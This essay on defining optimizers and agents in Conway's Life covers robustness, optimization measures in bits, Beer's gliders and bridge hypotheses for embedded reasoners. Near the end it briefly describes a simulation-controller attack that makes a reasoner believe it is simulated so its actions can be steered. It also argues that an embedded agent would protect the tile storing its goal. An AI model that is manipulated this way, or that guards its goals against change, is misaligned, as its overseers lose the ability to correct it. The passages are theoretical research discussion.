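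### An eater and a glider gun

Let $p$ be an eater and let $P = \{p\}$, so that the only target is an eater alone on the grid. Let $C$ be the set of contexts that contain only well-spaced gliders on a lane where the eater can absorb them. In each context, the eater absorbs the gliders one by one and then remains alone permanently, so it is robust for $P$ within $C$. Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to the ball in the valley, since many starting configurations lead to the same end state.

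They first allowed any spaceships travelling towards the eater, until a reader pointed out that the eater can absorb only gliders on a particular diagonal. The same reader noted that the basin contains much more than gliders, because countless patterns die out by themselves. A context with one glider flying away from the eater is outside the basin because the grid never contains the eater alone, even though nothing touches it. If we instead let $P$ be all configurations with an intact eater in that place, this context belongs to the basin.

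A glider gun at the centre of the grid is an example of retargetability. We divide the grid into four quadrants and let $P_i$ be the set of configurations with a glider in quadrant $i$. We get $p_i$ by rotating the gun until it fires into that quadrant. The contexts in $C$ can contain any objects that never change, such as blocks, provided they leave room for the gun and its line of fire in all four orientations. All four lines have to be clear because the same $C$ must work for every goal.

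Whether the rotation is a "small" change depends on how we measure it. It takes only a few words to describe, but Gosper's gun has 36 live cells, so rotating it can change as many as 72 cells. Krakovna and Kumar's other example, a Turing machine built in Life, is retargetable by any of their measures, because it only needs a different input on its tape.

### Why the block and the glider fall short

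Krakovna and Kumar liken a glider to a satellite, which Flint gave as an example of a system that doesn't optimize. A satellite pushed into a new orbit has no tendency to return to the old one, and a glider redirected by a collision doesn't return to its old path either.

They liken a block to a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but if a drop gets out, nothing brings it back. The comparison is slightly unfair to the block, which can repair one kind of damage. If we delete one of its cells, the other three have two live neighbours each and survive, while the missing cell has three and is reborn. But a context can't delete that cell at the start, because the mask protects it, and the block copes badly with things that contexts can do. Here is what happens when the context contains a single live cell just outside the mask:

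```
step 0     step 1     step 2
. . . .    . . . .    . O . .
O O . .    O O O .    O . O .
O O . O    O O O .    O . O .
. . . .    . . . .    . O . .
```

The block turns into a beehive, a six-cell pattern that never changes, so it never becomes a block again. If the stray cell is one place lower, nothing survives:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4     step 5
O O . .    O O . .    O . O .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
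O O . .    O O O .    O . O .    O . O .    . O . .    . . . .
. . . O    . . . .    . O . .    . O . .    . O . .    . . . .
```

By symmetry, eight positions of the stray cell produce a beehive and eight produce an empty grid. A stray cell anywhere else outside the mask dies at the first step without affecting the block.

Such fragility is normal in Life. Cunningham wrote in reply to Krakovna and Kumar that it was an open problem whether any pattern can recover from a change to any single cell. Even a pattern that could absorb one glider from any direction was only hypothetical. He proposed a wall that would collapse the same way wherever a glider hit it, so that machinery inside could clear the known debris and rebuild the wall.

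### The size of a basin and of a target

A system seems more like an optimizer if its basin is large and its target is small, but Krakovna and Kumar found no satisfactory way to measure either. Counting contexts doesn't work because even the block would have an infinite basin. A single stray cell harms the block in 16 positions and does not harm it in infinitely many others.

Because of this problem, they corrected one of their examples. They had listed the empty grid as an optimizing system because one or two live cells added to it die and leave it empty again. They later realised that every finite pattern passes this test, since we can always add the extra cells in empty space far away. A commenter defended the original example. If two distant planets are about to collide, the universe is an optimizing system for that collision, whatever people on Earth are doing. An eater and a lone dying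 cell far away are likewise two optimizing systems, and we can analyse them separately as long as neither can affect the other in time. This is a sensible way to set irrelevant cells aside, but we still need a measure for the contexts that do affect the pattern.

Targets raise the same difficulty. On an infinite grid, infinitely many configurations have a glider in the upper right quadrant and infinitely many have one somewhere, though the first target is clearly more demanding. Krakovna and Kumar also considered the number of live cells, the area they occupy, and Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. But the set of all configurations, which is the easiest target to reach, has a very short description.

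Without a measure of size, the definition of robustness excludes no pattern. Because $n$ can be 0, every pattern is robust for the set of configurations in which it starts. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, describes a general version of this problem, in which someone claims that a system was optimizing for exactly what it ended up doing.

Krakovna and Kumar's minimal property is meant to exclude such claims. It is the smallest $P$ for which a pattern is robust within a given $C$, and it represents the goal that the pattern appears to pursue. For the eater and its gliders, a minimal property is $\{p\}$, as we would hope. But a glider on an empty grid passes through infinitely many configurations without repeating one, and the set containing any one of them is a minimal property, so size gives no reason to call any of them the glider's goal.

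### When being easy to retarget is a weakness

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new goal, something in its surroundings might make that change. The Turing machine is easy to retarget because its behaviour depends on its tape. For the same reason, it isn't robust in any context where a passing glider alters the tape and the new result is incompatible with the old target.

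Retargetability and robustness don't always conflict, though. A pattern is retargetable if some small change would give it a new target, and it can still be robust if no context in $C$ makes that change. The gun has both properties because its contexts contain only objects that never move, which can't rotate it. A Turing machine could have both in more disruptive contexts if it had a shield around its tape. The shield would have to stop every disturbance in $C$, which Life builders find difficult.

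### Measuring optimization in bits

Dovetail's page reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system has won acceptance. One line of work tries to replace the undefined sizes with probabilities, starting from an older proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains his measure as the number of bits

$$-\log_2 \Pr(\text{an outcome at least this good}),$$

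where the probability is the one that would apply by default, without the optimizer. Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes is worth $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits.

The result depends heavily on the default. For the eater, we could run the same context with dead cells in place of the pattern. The gliders would then fly on forever and an eater would never be alone on the grid, so the eater would score infinitely many bits. We could instead replace the pattern with random cells. The eater's mask covers 28 cells, so a random filling would match the eater exactly about once in 268 million tries, and the eater would score at most 28 bits. Neither default is obviously right.

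A commenter on the same essay objected that the measure ignores difficulty. Suppose one button gives you a taco and the button next to it gives you the best possible world. Pressing the second button scores far more bits, although it is no harder than pressing the first.

*Optimisation Measures* (2023) asks whether a better measure could use utilities, which say how much better one outcome is than another. It lists six natural requirements. The measure should:

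- change continuously with the probabilities and utilities
- stay the same if we multiply all utilities by a positive number
- stay the same if we add a constant to all utilities
- be zero if expected utility hasn't changed
- rise whenever expected utility rises
- be an average of scores for the individual outcomes

Any measure that meets all six requirements is expected utility, up to a choice of scale and zero point. The sixth requirement reduces the measure to a score for each outcome, and the fifth makes these scores rank all gambles in the same order as the utilities do. A standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the scores equal the utilities, up to that same choice.

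The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's alternative gives up the averaging requirement. It measures the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well:

$$\min_{q}\ \sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \quad \text{where } q \text{ has at least the expected utility achieved.}$$

Here $p$ is the default distribution. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, making the good one certain scores 1 bit, but raising its probability to 75% scores only 0.19 bits. Averaging would give 0.5 bits, because 75% is halfway between 50% and 100%. The proposal is mathematically well behaved, but it also needs a default, and Life doesn't have one.

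### Orderings and reversible worlds

Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, replaces the target set with an ordering of states from worse to better. This suits a glider gun, which keeps adding gliders and never reaches a final target. *draft inferring minimizers* points out that orderings of infinite sets can have different shapes. For example, the integers have no lowest member in their usual order, but they start at 0 when ordered by absolute value.

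*Draft: The optimization toolbox* (Altair, 2023) proposes an experiment to measure a gun's robustness. The experimenter flips one cell of the grid, runs Life for 1,000 steps and counts the gliders, then repeats this for every cell. An undamaged Gosper gun would emit about 33 gliders in that time. Altair expects most flips to either make no difference or destroy the gun, with few results in between, but he had not yet run the test. Unlike Krakovna and Kumar's contexts, these flips can damage the pattern itself, and they might also help to show where the optimizer is on the grid.

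Altair had already questioned the choice of Life in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (Altair, 2022), which recommended reversible rules, as Christiano had. But he noted in the comments that long-term optimization is impossible in a finite reversible world. By the same counting that Margolus used to explain disorder, the basin can't be larger than the target set if the grid never leaves that set once inside.

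This argument doesn't apply to the ball in the valley, because the target there specifies only the ball's position. Friction turns the ball's energy into heat, and the motion of the surrounding molecules retains the information about where the ball started. A definition for reversible worlds therefore has to let the target describe only part of the configuration. It also needs a time limit, since a finite reversible world eventually returns to its starting configuration. Flint suggests such a limit because even a well-run house-building project will one day decay into a uniform gas.

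## Finding an agent in a grid that marks no boundaries

Krakovna and Kumar's definitions start with a pattern that someone has already picked out and a mask that marks the cells it will occupy. Life's rule provides no such mask, because it depends only on a cell and its eight neighbours and works the same way inside a machine as outside. We can't identify a glider with a fixed set of cells, because it keeps moving onto new ones. Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a textbook chapter, points out that hurricanes and people also persist while their material changes. To find agents in a grid, we first need a test for which patterns count as things.

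### Dennett's test for real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used Life to ask whether beliefs are real or just a convenient way of talking. He considers a pattern in data real if there is a description of it that compresses the data, even if nobody has found that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black squares with a few errors, describing the squares and listing the errors takes fewer bits.

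Gliders pass this test. On a 30 by 30 grid with opposite edges joined, it takes about 42 bits to specify which five cells are live. If they form a glider, 14 bits are enough, because a glider has 16 forms and 900 positions. Recognizing the glider also makes it easier to predict that it will move ten cells diagonally in 40 steps, which would take 36,000 updates to work out cell by cell.

A higher-level description saves more computation when the machine is larger. Dennett imagines a Life pattern of about $10^{13}$ cells that plays chess against itself. Someone who recognises it as a chess computer can predict its next output by looking for a good move, without following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction can still fail, for example if the program plays badly.

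Dennett imagines two people who bet on the same noisy data using different patterns. If both make money, he counts both patterns as real, even if the bettors disagree about which parts of the data are noise. There may be no deeper fact that decides between them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know where an agent ends. One observer may regard a glider gun as a machine that emits separate objects, another may regard the gun and its stream as one growing object, and both will predict well.

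Counting bits also leaves out part of why gliders are useful. The rule and the starting configuration already compress the whole history without any reference to gliders. After the first step, tracking gliders mainly saves calculation, and how much that matters depends on the observer's computing power.

Other philosophers have looked for a test that depends less on the observer. Millhouse (2021) asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of a pattern, and argues that a short program is enough when the instance is genuine. Eric Steinhart counts gliders and blinkers as "software objects" because they follow rules that are independent of the rule for cells.

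### The glider as a self-maintaining unit

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, uses the glider as a toy model of a living thing. He builds on the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined life by autopoiesis, or self-production. In their account, a living cell is a network of processes that keeps producing the components it needs to continue. Beer argues that a glider resembles such a network because its grid cells at one step produce the arrangement that keeps it going at the next.

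This changes where the glider ends. Its five live cells behave as they should only if the cells touching them are dead, so Beer includes those 17 dead cells in the glider. Another 24 cells surround these 22. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) tries all $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216 ways of filling the 24 cells, with everything further out dead, and checks whether there is still a glider one step later. A glider alternates between two basic forms, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. They survive these surroundings:

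| Form | Effect on the glider | Number of surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | Continues as if undisturbed | 8,320 |
| Wedge | Keeps its direction but skips a stage | 21,112 |
| Wedge | Reverses direction | 43,008 |
| Rocket | Continues as if undisturbed | 15,456 |
| Rocket | Turns through a right angle | 7,040 |

The remaining 16,683,428 surroundings destroy both forms. Maturana and Varela call the set of interactions that a system survives its cognitive domain, and Beer uses the term in the same way. In this sense a glider can "know" very little. It responds to its surroundings in only six ways, counting two kinds of reversal, and it can't distinguish between surroundings that have the same effect.

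The counts make the glider look more fragile than it usually is because they weight every filling of the surrounding cells equally. If live cells were scattered independently at the 2.8% density of ash, all 24 surrounding cells would be dead about half the time.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul reached the same map of responses without trying every case. They derived it by describing the glider as a network of 352 local processes with 5,912 links between them. When they also let the next layer of cells vary, a glider survived the next step in only about 0.13% of cases, compared with an average of 0.28% for its two forms when everything further out is dead.

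A glider also changes its surroundings, which then affect it. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) tracked both effects to work out every possible "life" of a glider in sufficiently small Life grids.

Beer's method starts from a description of one kind of individual and works out everything such an individual can survive. It doesn't search a grid for individuals of unknown kinds. It also depends on a judgement about what counts as the same individual. When a glider reverses direction, Beer treats it as the same glider in a new state, but someone else might say that one glider died and another formed from its remains.

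A system can survive without being an agent. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) proposes comparing how much a system and its surroundings each contribute to the system's next state. If the system contributes more, it determines itself to some degree. On the paper's account, this self-determination is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

### Patterns held together by probability

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, wanted a test that does not rely on a prior definition of a glider. The test must follow an agent both when it moves and when its material changes, and it must let the agent occupy different cells in different possible histories. Some earlier methods fail the last requirement because they divide cells between agent and environment using averages over all histories, so the division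 is the same in every history.

Their test applies to patterns in space and time. Such a pattern specifies the states of some chosen cells at some chosen steps, and may leave out all others. To test a pattern $x$, we divide it into parts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and compare the probability of the whole with the probability of the parts occurring independently:

$$\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots}.$$

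The pattern is integrated if this number is positive for every possible division into two or more parts.

For example, take a world with two cells, A and B, that never change. Each is live with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The pattern "A is live at steps 1 and 2" has probability 1/2, and so does each of its two parts. The result is $\log_2(\tfrac12/\tfrac14) = 1$ bit, so the pattern is integrated. Now add "B is live at step 1", which makes the probability of the whole pattern 1/4. Splitting it into its three parts still gives 1 bit, but separating the B part from the two A parts gives $\log_2(\tfrac14/\tfrac14) = 0$. The larger pattern is therefore not integrated, as we would hope, since B is independent of A.

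The number of ways to divide cells into groups grows very quickly, reaching 115,975 for just ten cells. In their Life experiments, Biehl and colleagues therefore calculated the value only for the division into single cells. The example shows that this value can be positive even when a pattern is not integrated.

The experiment used a 4 by 4 grid with opposite edges joined, made all 65,536 starting configurations equally likely, and examined steps 8 to 10. An empty grid scored 4.9, while the two highest-scoring histories reached 81.9 and 85.4. The next test selected 14 of the 16 cells at each step of a history with a moving pattern. The best selections scored 54.4 and the worst 32.5. The selected cells changed from step to step, so the measure can in principle follow something that moves. Shifting the starting configuration down by one cell lowered the old selection's score to 39.8, but shifting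 the selection as well brought it back to 54.4.

That last result was inevitable, because Life and the starting probabilities both treat all positions alike. The other results are also weak evidence. Beer's glider has 22 cells, more than the whole grid contains, and Biehl and colleagues call the results inconclusive about structures that matter for agents.

Biehl developed the measure further in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018). He scores each pattern by its weakest division and formally defines action and perception, though not goals. He tests whole histories rather than one step at a time because, when two gliders collide and one comes out, a filter that highlights gliders at each step can't show whether that glider is one of the original two.

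### An agent as a region of cells

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) approached the problem from machine learning. They wanted to describe an agent that always has more to learn because its world is bigger than it is. They put the agent inside a world with a local, computationally universal rule instead of imposing a memory limit, and gave Life as an example of such a world.

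An agent can be defined as an automaton simulated on a finite set of cells. Some cells hold its input, some its output and the rest its internal state. One function computes the output from the input and internal state, and another updates the internal state. If the input cells contain everything that can affect the internal state during one update, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary learning agent that observes part of its environment and acts on it.

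The paper then defines interactivity, a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting. Let $b$ stand for the agent's inputs and outputs over the next $T$ updates, and let $h$ stand for its past inputs and outputs. Then

$$\text{interactivity} = K(b) - K(b \mid h),$$

where $K(b)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $b$, and $K(b \mid h)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $h$. A block in empty space scores almost nothing because its future is simple. So does an agent whose future is random, because its past doesn't help to predict it. A high score needs a future that is complicated but follows from experience.

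The main theorem states that the highest interactivity an agent can achieve grows with its capacity $C$, which its finite internal state limits:

$$\alpha C - O(1) \;\le\; \text{maximum interactivity} \;\le\; C + O(1),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1 and $O(1)$ stands for a constant. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the automaton generates its own behaviour, although the definition of behaviour includes inputs from outside. Suppose the surroundings keep sending in the same random string of a million bits. Even a one-bit automaton that merely copies its input would have an interactivity of about a million bits over the next repetition, because the future is complicated and the past reveals it. To rescue the limit, the constant would have to depend on the surroundings.

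The assumption is more reasonable for an agent that observes only its own outputs, which is the case Lewandowski and colleagues tested. Their experiments used neural networks rather than Life patterns. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and larger ones reached higher levels of it, while the interactivity of standard nonlinear networks collapsed.

This framework takes the agent's cells as given, so it can't find an agent in an unlabelled grid. A fixed set of cells also suits a stationary computer better than a glider, which soon leaves any small region.

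### Searching for individuals that survive obstacles

Life builders design their machines by hand for a fixed rule. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, let a computer search for both the rule and the starting pattern. They used Lenia, a continuous relative of Life in which a cell's state is a number between 0 and 1. The world had one layer of fixed obstacles and another of matter from which an individual might form.

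For each target position, the program used gradient descent to make many small changes to the rule and the starting pattern, each bringing the matter closer to a compact disk at the target after 50 steps. Early targets were near the start, and later ones were further away among randomly placed obstacles, so the matter had to move faster and recover from collisions. The program reused earlier successes as starting points for harder targets.

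A separate filter then decided what counted as an individual. The matter had to stay together in one piece, without vanishing or exploding, for longer than in training. To count as moving, it also had to travel a minimum distance. Hamon and colleagues ran the search ten times and compared it with random sampling, using about 117,000 simulations for each method:

| | Guided search | Random sampling |
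|---|---|---|
| Moving individuals | 486 | 30 |
| Of these, survived more than 95% of obstacle tests | 261 | 20 |

Nine of the ten guided runs found at least one robust moving individual. Of the moving individuals found by random sampling, 67% were robust, compared with 54% of those from the guided runs. But the guided figure includes individuals from early in the search, before training involved obstacles, and the best guided ones were faster among obstacles. They also coped with conditions absent from training, such as cells that update at random times, though fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them.

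These individuals have no separate sensors. An obstacle changes how the body moves by deforming it. They are far more resilient than a glider, but their rule was chosen for that resilience, while Conway chose the glider's rule for other reasons. The search shows that some simple worlds support robust individuals, not that such individuals are common in untuned worlds. It also avoids much of the boundary problem, because obstacles have their own layer and the filter accepts only a single compact body.

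### One glider and one eater

A collision that Life players understand completely shows how much these approaches differ. Here a glider arrives from the upper left and meets an eater:

```
step 0            step 1            step 2            step 3
. . O . . . . .   . O . . . . . .   . . O . . . . .   . . . . . . . .
O . O . . . . .   . . O O . . . .   . . . O . . . .   . . O . . . . .
. O O . . . . .   . O O O . . . .   . O . . . . . .   . . . . . . . .
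. . . . O O . .   . . . O O O . .   . . . . . O . .   . . . . O O . .
. . . . O . O .   . . . . O . O .   . . . O O . O .   . . . . O . O .
. . . . . . O .   . . . . . . O .   . . . . . . O .   . . . . . . O .
. . . . . . O O   . . . . . . O O   . . . . . . O O   . . . . . . O O
```

At step 1, two new live cells form a bridge between the glider and the eater. Both bridge cells die of overcrowding at step 2, when the glider falls apart and the eater is damaged. The eater has recovered by step 3, and the last stray cell disappears at step 4.

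Dennett thinks "the eater eats the glider" describes a real pattern because it lets us predict step 4 without calculating the steps in between. We can't tell from this description exactly when the glider stops existing, and he wouldn't expect a deeper fact to settle it.

Under Beer's definition, the glider exists at step 0 and is gone at step 1. All five cells that would be live in an undisturbed glider are live at step 1, but the bridge occupies two cells that should be dead. By the same standard, the eater also stops existing at step 1 and reappears at step 3, although people who use eaters regard it as the same object throughout. Biehl notes that Beer's approach needs further decisions for structures that temporarily lose their organisation.

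The measure of Biehl and colleagues can span such a gap, because a pattern may include the eater at steps 0 and 4 and leave out the steps in between. But it has trouble distinguishing the glider from the eater. At step 0, the upper bridge cell's eight neighbours include two live cells from the glider and one from the eater. If all starting configurations are equally likely, every division of the pattern formed by these eight cells at step 0 and the bridge cell at step 1 gives a positive result. The smallest, $\log_2(4/3)$ or about 0.4 bits, comes from separating a single live neighbour from the rest. The pattern is therefore integrated, although it contains parts of both the glider and the eater. The same calculation works for any birth in Life from a random start, so integration is far too weak a condition to single out agents.

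In the framework of Lewandowski and colleagues, we could draw a fixed region around the eater and treat the glider as an input. The eater's internal state changes for a few steps and then returns to what it was, so the eater can't learn from the encounter. If we draw the region around the glider instead, the glider soon leaves it. A region large enough to hold both would contain the whole collision and have no input.

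## How a reasoner could locate itself in a grid world

Beer, Biehl and others who search for agents in a grid can look at every cell. A reasoner inside the grid has only its own experiences, and must work out from them what kind of world it is in. Even knowing the correct rule and starting configuration would not be enough to predict its experiences, because these determine the state of every cell at every step but not which cells belong to the reasoner or how the states of those cells become sensations. A belief that supplies this missing information is called a bridge hypothesis.

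### Cai's two hypotheses

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI safety, introduced an imaginary reasoner called Cai in 2013 and returned to it in *Bridge Collapse* (2014). Cai has experienced a series of 16 colours, each of them cyan, yellow or magenta:

```
CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY
```

Cai assumes that its world is an automaton of three by three tiles, each white, grey or black, and that Cai is the black tile in the centre. Diagonal neighbours have no effect in this world, so Cai can sense only four tiles. It interprets each group of four colours as one observation of the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

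Under hypothesis A, the bridge is simple. Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. The laws are complicated:

- Adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, but a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps only the first half of the first law, so adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else ever changes. Its bridge instead has an exception that makes a grey tile to the north look cyan, as a black one would.

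Suppose "exchange" means that every grey tile touching a white one turns white, and every white tile touching a grey one turns grey. Both hypotheses then reproduce everything Cai has experienced. In this diagram, `.` is white, `o` is grey and `#` is black:

```
         step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4   step 5

A        . . .    . . o    . # .    . . o    . # .
         . # o    . # .    . # o    . # .    . # o
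         # # #    # # #    # # #    # # #    # # #
         CYYM     CYYY     CYCM     CYYY     CYCM

B        . . .    . . o    . o .    o . o    . o .
         . # o    . # .    . # o    . # .    o # o
         # # #    # # #    # # #    # # #    # # #
         CYYM     CYYY     CYCM     CYYY     CMCM
```

The two worlds are identical for two steps. At step 3 the northern tile is black under A and grey under B, but Cai has the same experience either way. Under B, the grey then spreads to the upper left corner and from there to the western tile, where Cai can detect it. The next glance will be CYCM if A is true and CMCM if B is true.

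### How much a bridge should cost

If bridges can be as complicated as we like, any world fits any experience. Bensinger's example is a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. An empty Life grid also works if its bridge is a list on which the grid looks cyan at step 1, yellow at step 2, and so on. Such a list exists for every possible series of colours, so this hypothesis gives Cai no reason to expect any particular colour next. Insisting on the simplest possible bridge is also a mistake, because Cai would then conclude that the world consists of cyan, yellow and magenta patches.

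Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of induction in the 1960s, proposed a way to balance the two. We write each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the experiences, and give a program of $\ell$ bits the weight

$$w = 2^{-\ell}.$$

Each additional bit in a program's length halves its weight. We discard programs whose output contradicts the experiences so far and combine the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. Switching programming languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language also runs in another if we put a translator in front of it.

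We can make a rough count for Cai. There are 6 ways to match three shades to three colours and 24 ways to match four tiles to four places in the series, so the basic bridge is one of 144 possibilities and takes about 7.2 bits to specify. B's exception specifies one of four directions, one of three shades and one of two wrong colours, which gives 24 possibilities, or 4.6 bits. A needs three extra clauses in its laws. The first alone specifies one of three shades for the tile, one of six pairs of shades for the tiles on either side of it, and one of two new shades, which gives 36 possibilities, or 5.2 bits. On this count B is shorter and deserves more weight, although a language with a convenient word for one of A's clauses could reverse the order.

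A bare list of colours takes 1.6 bits per colour, or about 25 bits so far. That is no more than A or B needs, because describing the eight tiles around Cai at step 1 already takes 12.7 bits, before we add any laws or a bridge. But each further glance adds 6.3 bits to the list and none to A or B as long as their predictions come true, so the list soon becomes longer than either.

### Counting bits for a Life world

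A rule of the same type as Life's specifies, for each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8, whether a dead cell becomes live and whether a live cell survives. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices. In a grid of a million by a million cells that runs for a million steps, an address specifies one of $10^{18}$ combinations of cell and step.

| Part of the description | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
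| Rule | $2^{18}$ | 18 |
| Starting pattern within a 3 by 3 square, rest of the grid empty | $2^{9}$ | 9 |
| Random starting grid | $2^{10^{12}}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Address of one cell at one step | $10^{18}$ | 60 |

These figures don't include the program that runs the grid, which is the same for every rule. They also don't include the rest of the bridge, which must map cells to sensations and track the reasoner if it moves.

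With a simple starting pattern, the address takes more than twice as many bits to describe as the rule and the pattern together. With a random start, the descriptions of the rule and the address are both negligible compared with that of the start itself. A grid that looks random can still have a short description. For example, a short program could fill it with the middle column of rule 30.

A reasoner doesn't have to know the whole starting grid, though. Each random grid has a tiny weight, but there are so many that their combined weight is the same as if the starting grid needed no description. Each new experience rules out the grids that don't fit it, so the reasoner has to specify only what it has experienced and can leave the rest of the grid unspecified.

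### Running every world at once

To run one particular random grid, a program must contain the states of all $10^{12}$ cells. A program that runs every possible starting grid is far shorter, because it only has to count from 0 to $2^{10^{12}} - 1$ and use the binary digits of each number as a starting grid.

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, extended this argument to every world that a computer could run. Some programs never stop, so his master program can't run them all one after another. Instead, it gives every second step of computing time to the first program on a list of all programs, every second remaining step to the next program, and so on, so that every step of every computable world is eventually computed. The master program is very short, whereas most individual worlds need very long programs because there are too few short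 programs for all of them. Schmidhuber concluded that a set-up in which all worlds run is simpler than one in which only ours does, and therefore more attractive.

The master program is short, but it can't be used on its own to make predictions. Hutter (2009) illustrates this in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* with an even simpler "theory", the binary numbers written in a single string: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. This string contains every finite string of bits, including a complete record of our universe if such a record is finite. But finding the record requires knowing where it starts, and the number that gives its position is about as long as the record itself. Similarly, someone who runs all the starting grids and wants a prediction for one of them must first give that grid's number, which again takes $10^{12}$ bits.

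Hutter therefore compares theories by the total length of three parts:

$$\text{Length(initial conditions)} + \text{Length(laws)} + \text{Length(observer's location)}.$$

In the formal version, one program $q$ generates the world, and a second program $s$, which is a precise form of bridge hypothesis, extracts the observer's experiences from it. The best theory is the pair with the smallest total length that reproduces all experiences so far. Schmidhuber's master program together with the number of our own world is a good theory by this standard, but it is slightly longer than the program for our world alone, so running all the other worlds does not improve the theory.

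Locating a person within our universe takes few bits by comparison. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits to pick the Earth from eight planets and 33 bits to pick one person from seven billion. A model with the Sun at the centre of the solar system therefore needs 3 extra bits to locate the Earth, but its simpler laws save more than that. The three estimates total 111 bits, whereas he guesses that a program that runs known physics would take about 20,000 characters, or 160,000 bits. The total would still be tiny by comparison if the shortest such program were a tenth as long.

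The 111 bits are enough only if the program can already recognise stars, planets and people, and defining those would take more bits. Hutter's alternative is to give coordinates in space and time. For the observable universe, at a resolution of one Planck length and one Planck time, this takes about 820 bits, which is still a small number. But the program must also separate the observer's sense organs from everything else near those coordinates, and no one has a satisfactory way to draw that boundary even for a glider.

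### Copies and simulated worlds

A grid may contain the same reasoner more than once. An infinite random Life grid contains every finite starting pattern infinitely often, so if some finite pattern can grow into a reasoner with certain memories, the grid contains infinitely many copies of that reasoner. The copies have had the same experiences so far, but their experiences may differ at the next step, when different debris reaches them. A copy could know the rule and the complete starting grid and still not know which of these futures to expect.

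Solomonoff's method handles multiple copies of a reasoner by adding up the weights of all programs that fit its observations. If 1,024 copies exist among $10^{18}$ possible addresses, each about 60 bits long, then 1,024 addresses fit, and their combined weight equals that of a single 50-bit address. If three quarters of the copies are about to see a flash and all the addresses are equally long, each copy should assign a 75% probability to seeing one.

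Under this weighting, a world gains weight merely by containing more copies of the reasoner, although its laws are no simpler. Copies with shorter addresses also count for more. The cell (0, 0) at step 1,000 has a shorter description than the cell (583204, 771936) at step 418,357. If the first address takes 20 bits and the second 60, a copy at the first counts about a trillion times as much as a copy at the second, even though Life's rule treats all cells alike.

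Simulated worlds further weaken the link between rule and experience. Since Life is universal, a pattern in it can run any other automaton, or any physics that a computer can simulate, with reasoners inside. Those reasoners would discover the laws of the simulated world and might never suspect that Life's rule underlies them. Schmidhuber notes that some worlds will contain computers that run all possible worlds, including worlds with more such computers, and so on without end. The 18 bits of Life's rule are therefore compatible with almost any computable experience, much as the ruliad is. The predictions of such a theory depend almost entirely on the starting grid and the bridge.

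A reasoner should usually prefer the direct hypothesis, because "the world follows rule X" is normally shorter than "the world is a Life grid containing a computer that runs rule X, and I am in the computer". But Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel warn that someone who controls a simulation could reverse this by putting the reasoner's inputs in a conspicuous place, such as cell (0, 0), which makes the bridge very short. A reasoner that relies on description length could then become convinced that it is in the simulation, and the controller could exploit this belief to influence the reasoner's actions in the real world. The attack requires the reasoner to work out what a hypothetical controller would want, so it is a concern mainly for very capable reasoners.

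### Reasoners outside their own worlds

In Hutter's standard model of an intelligent agent, the agent and its environment are two separate machines that exchange bits. Bensinger calls such agents Cartesian, after René Descartes, who thought that mind and body were separate. A Cartesian agent may have an excellent model of its environment, but it assumes the environment can affect it only by sending it bits.

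This assumption is false for any pattern in a grid. Bensinger imagines a more realistic Cai made of nine tiles, with a sensor on the left, a motor on the right and other tiles that store beliefs and goals. If an anvil crushes these tiles, Cai's experiences stop. Cartesian Cai can't consider this, because all its hypotheses are about which colour comes next. It might expect to go on seeing colours after its tiles are destroyed. A Cai that knew its experiences depended on the left-hand tile would protect that tile. If its goal was to turn tiles grey, it would also protect the tile that stored the goal, because a Cai with another goal would turn fewer tiles grey.

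Eliezer Yudkowsky took a similar view in the comments on Bensinger's essay. He considered Hutter's and Schmidhuber's designs much closer to a clean solution than programs that modify themselves in an ad hoc way, but he thought Solomonoff induction was the wrong foundation.

One reply is that ordinary induction builds a bridge, so nobody has to add one by hand. Suppose the agent's inputs come from a computer in a world with simple laws. The shortest program that predicts those inputs will probably simulate the world, find the computer and read off its inputs, just as Hutter's program $s$ does. This is convincing as long as the computer exists. Once the anvil has destroyed it, the program has nothing to read, and the agent must use some other program that matched its past inputs. The reader who made this argument conceded that the result would be unpredictable.

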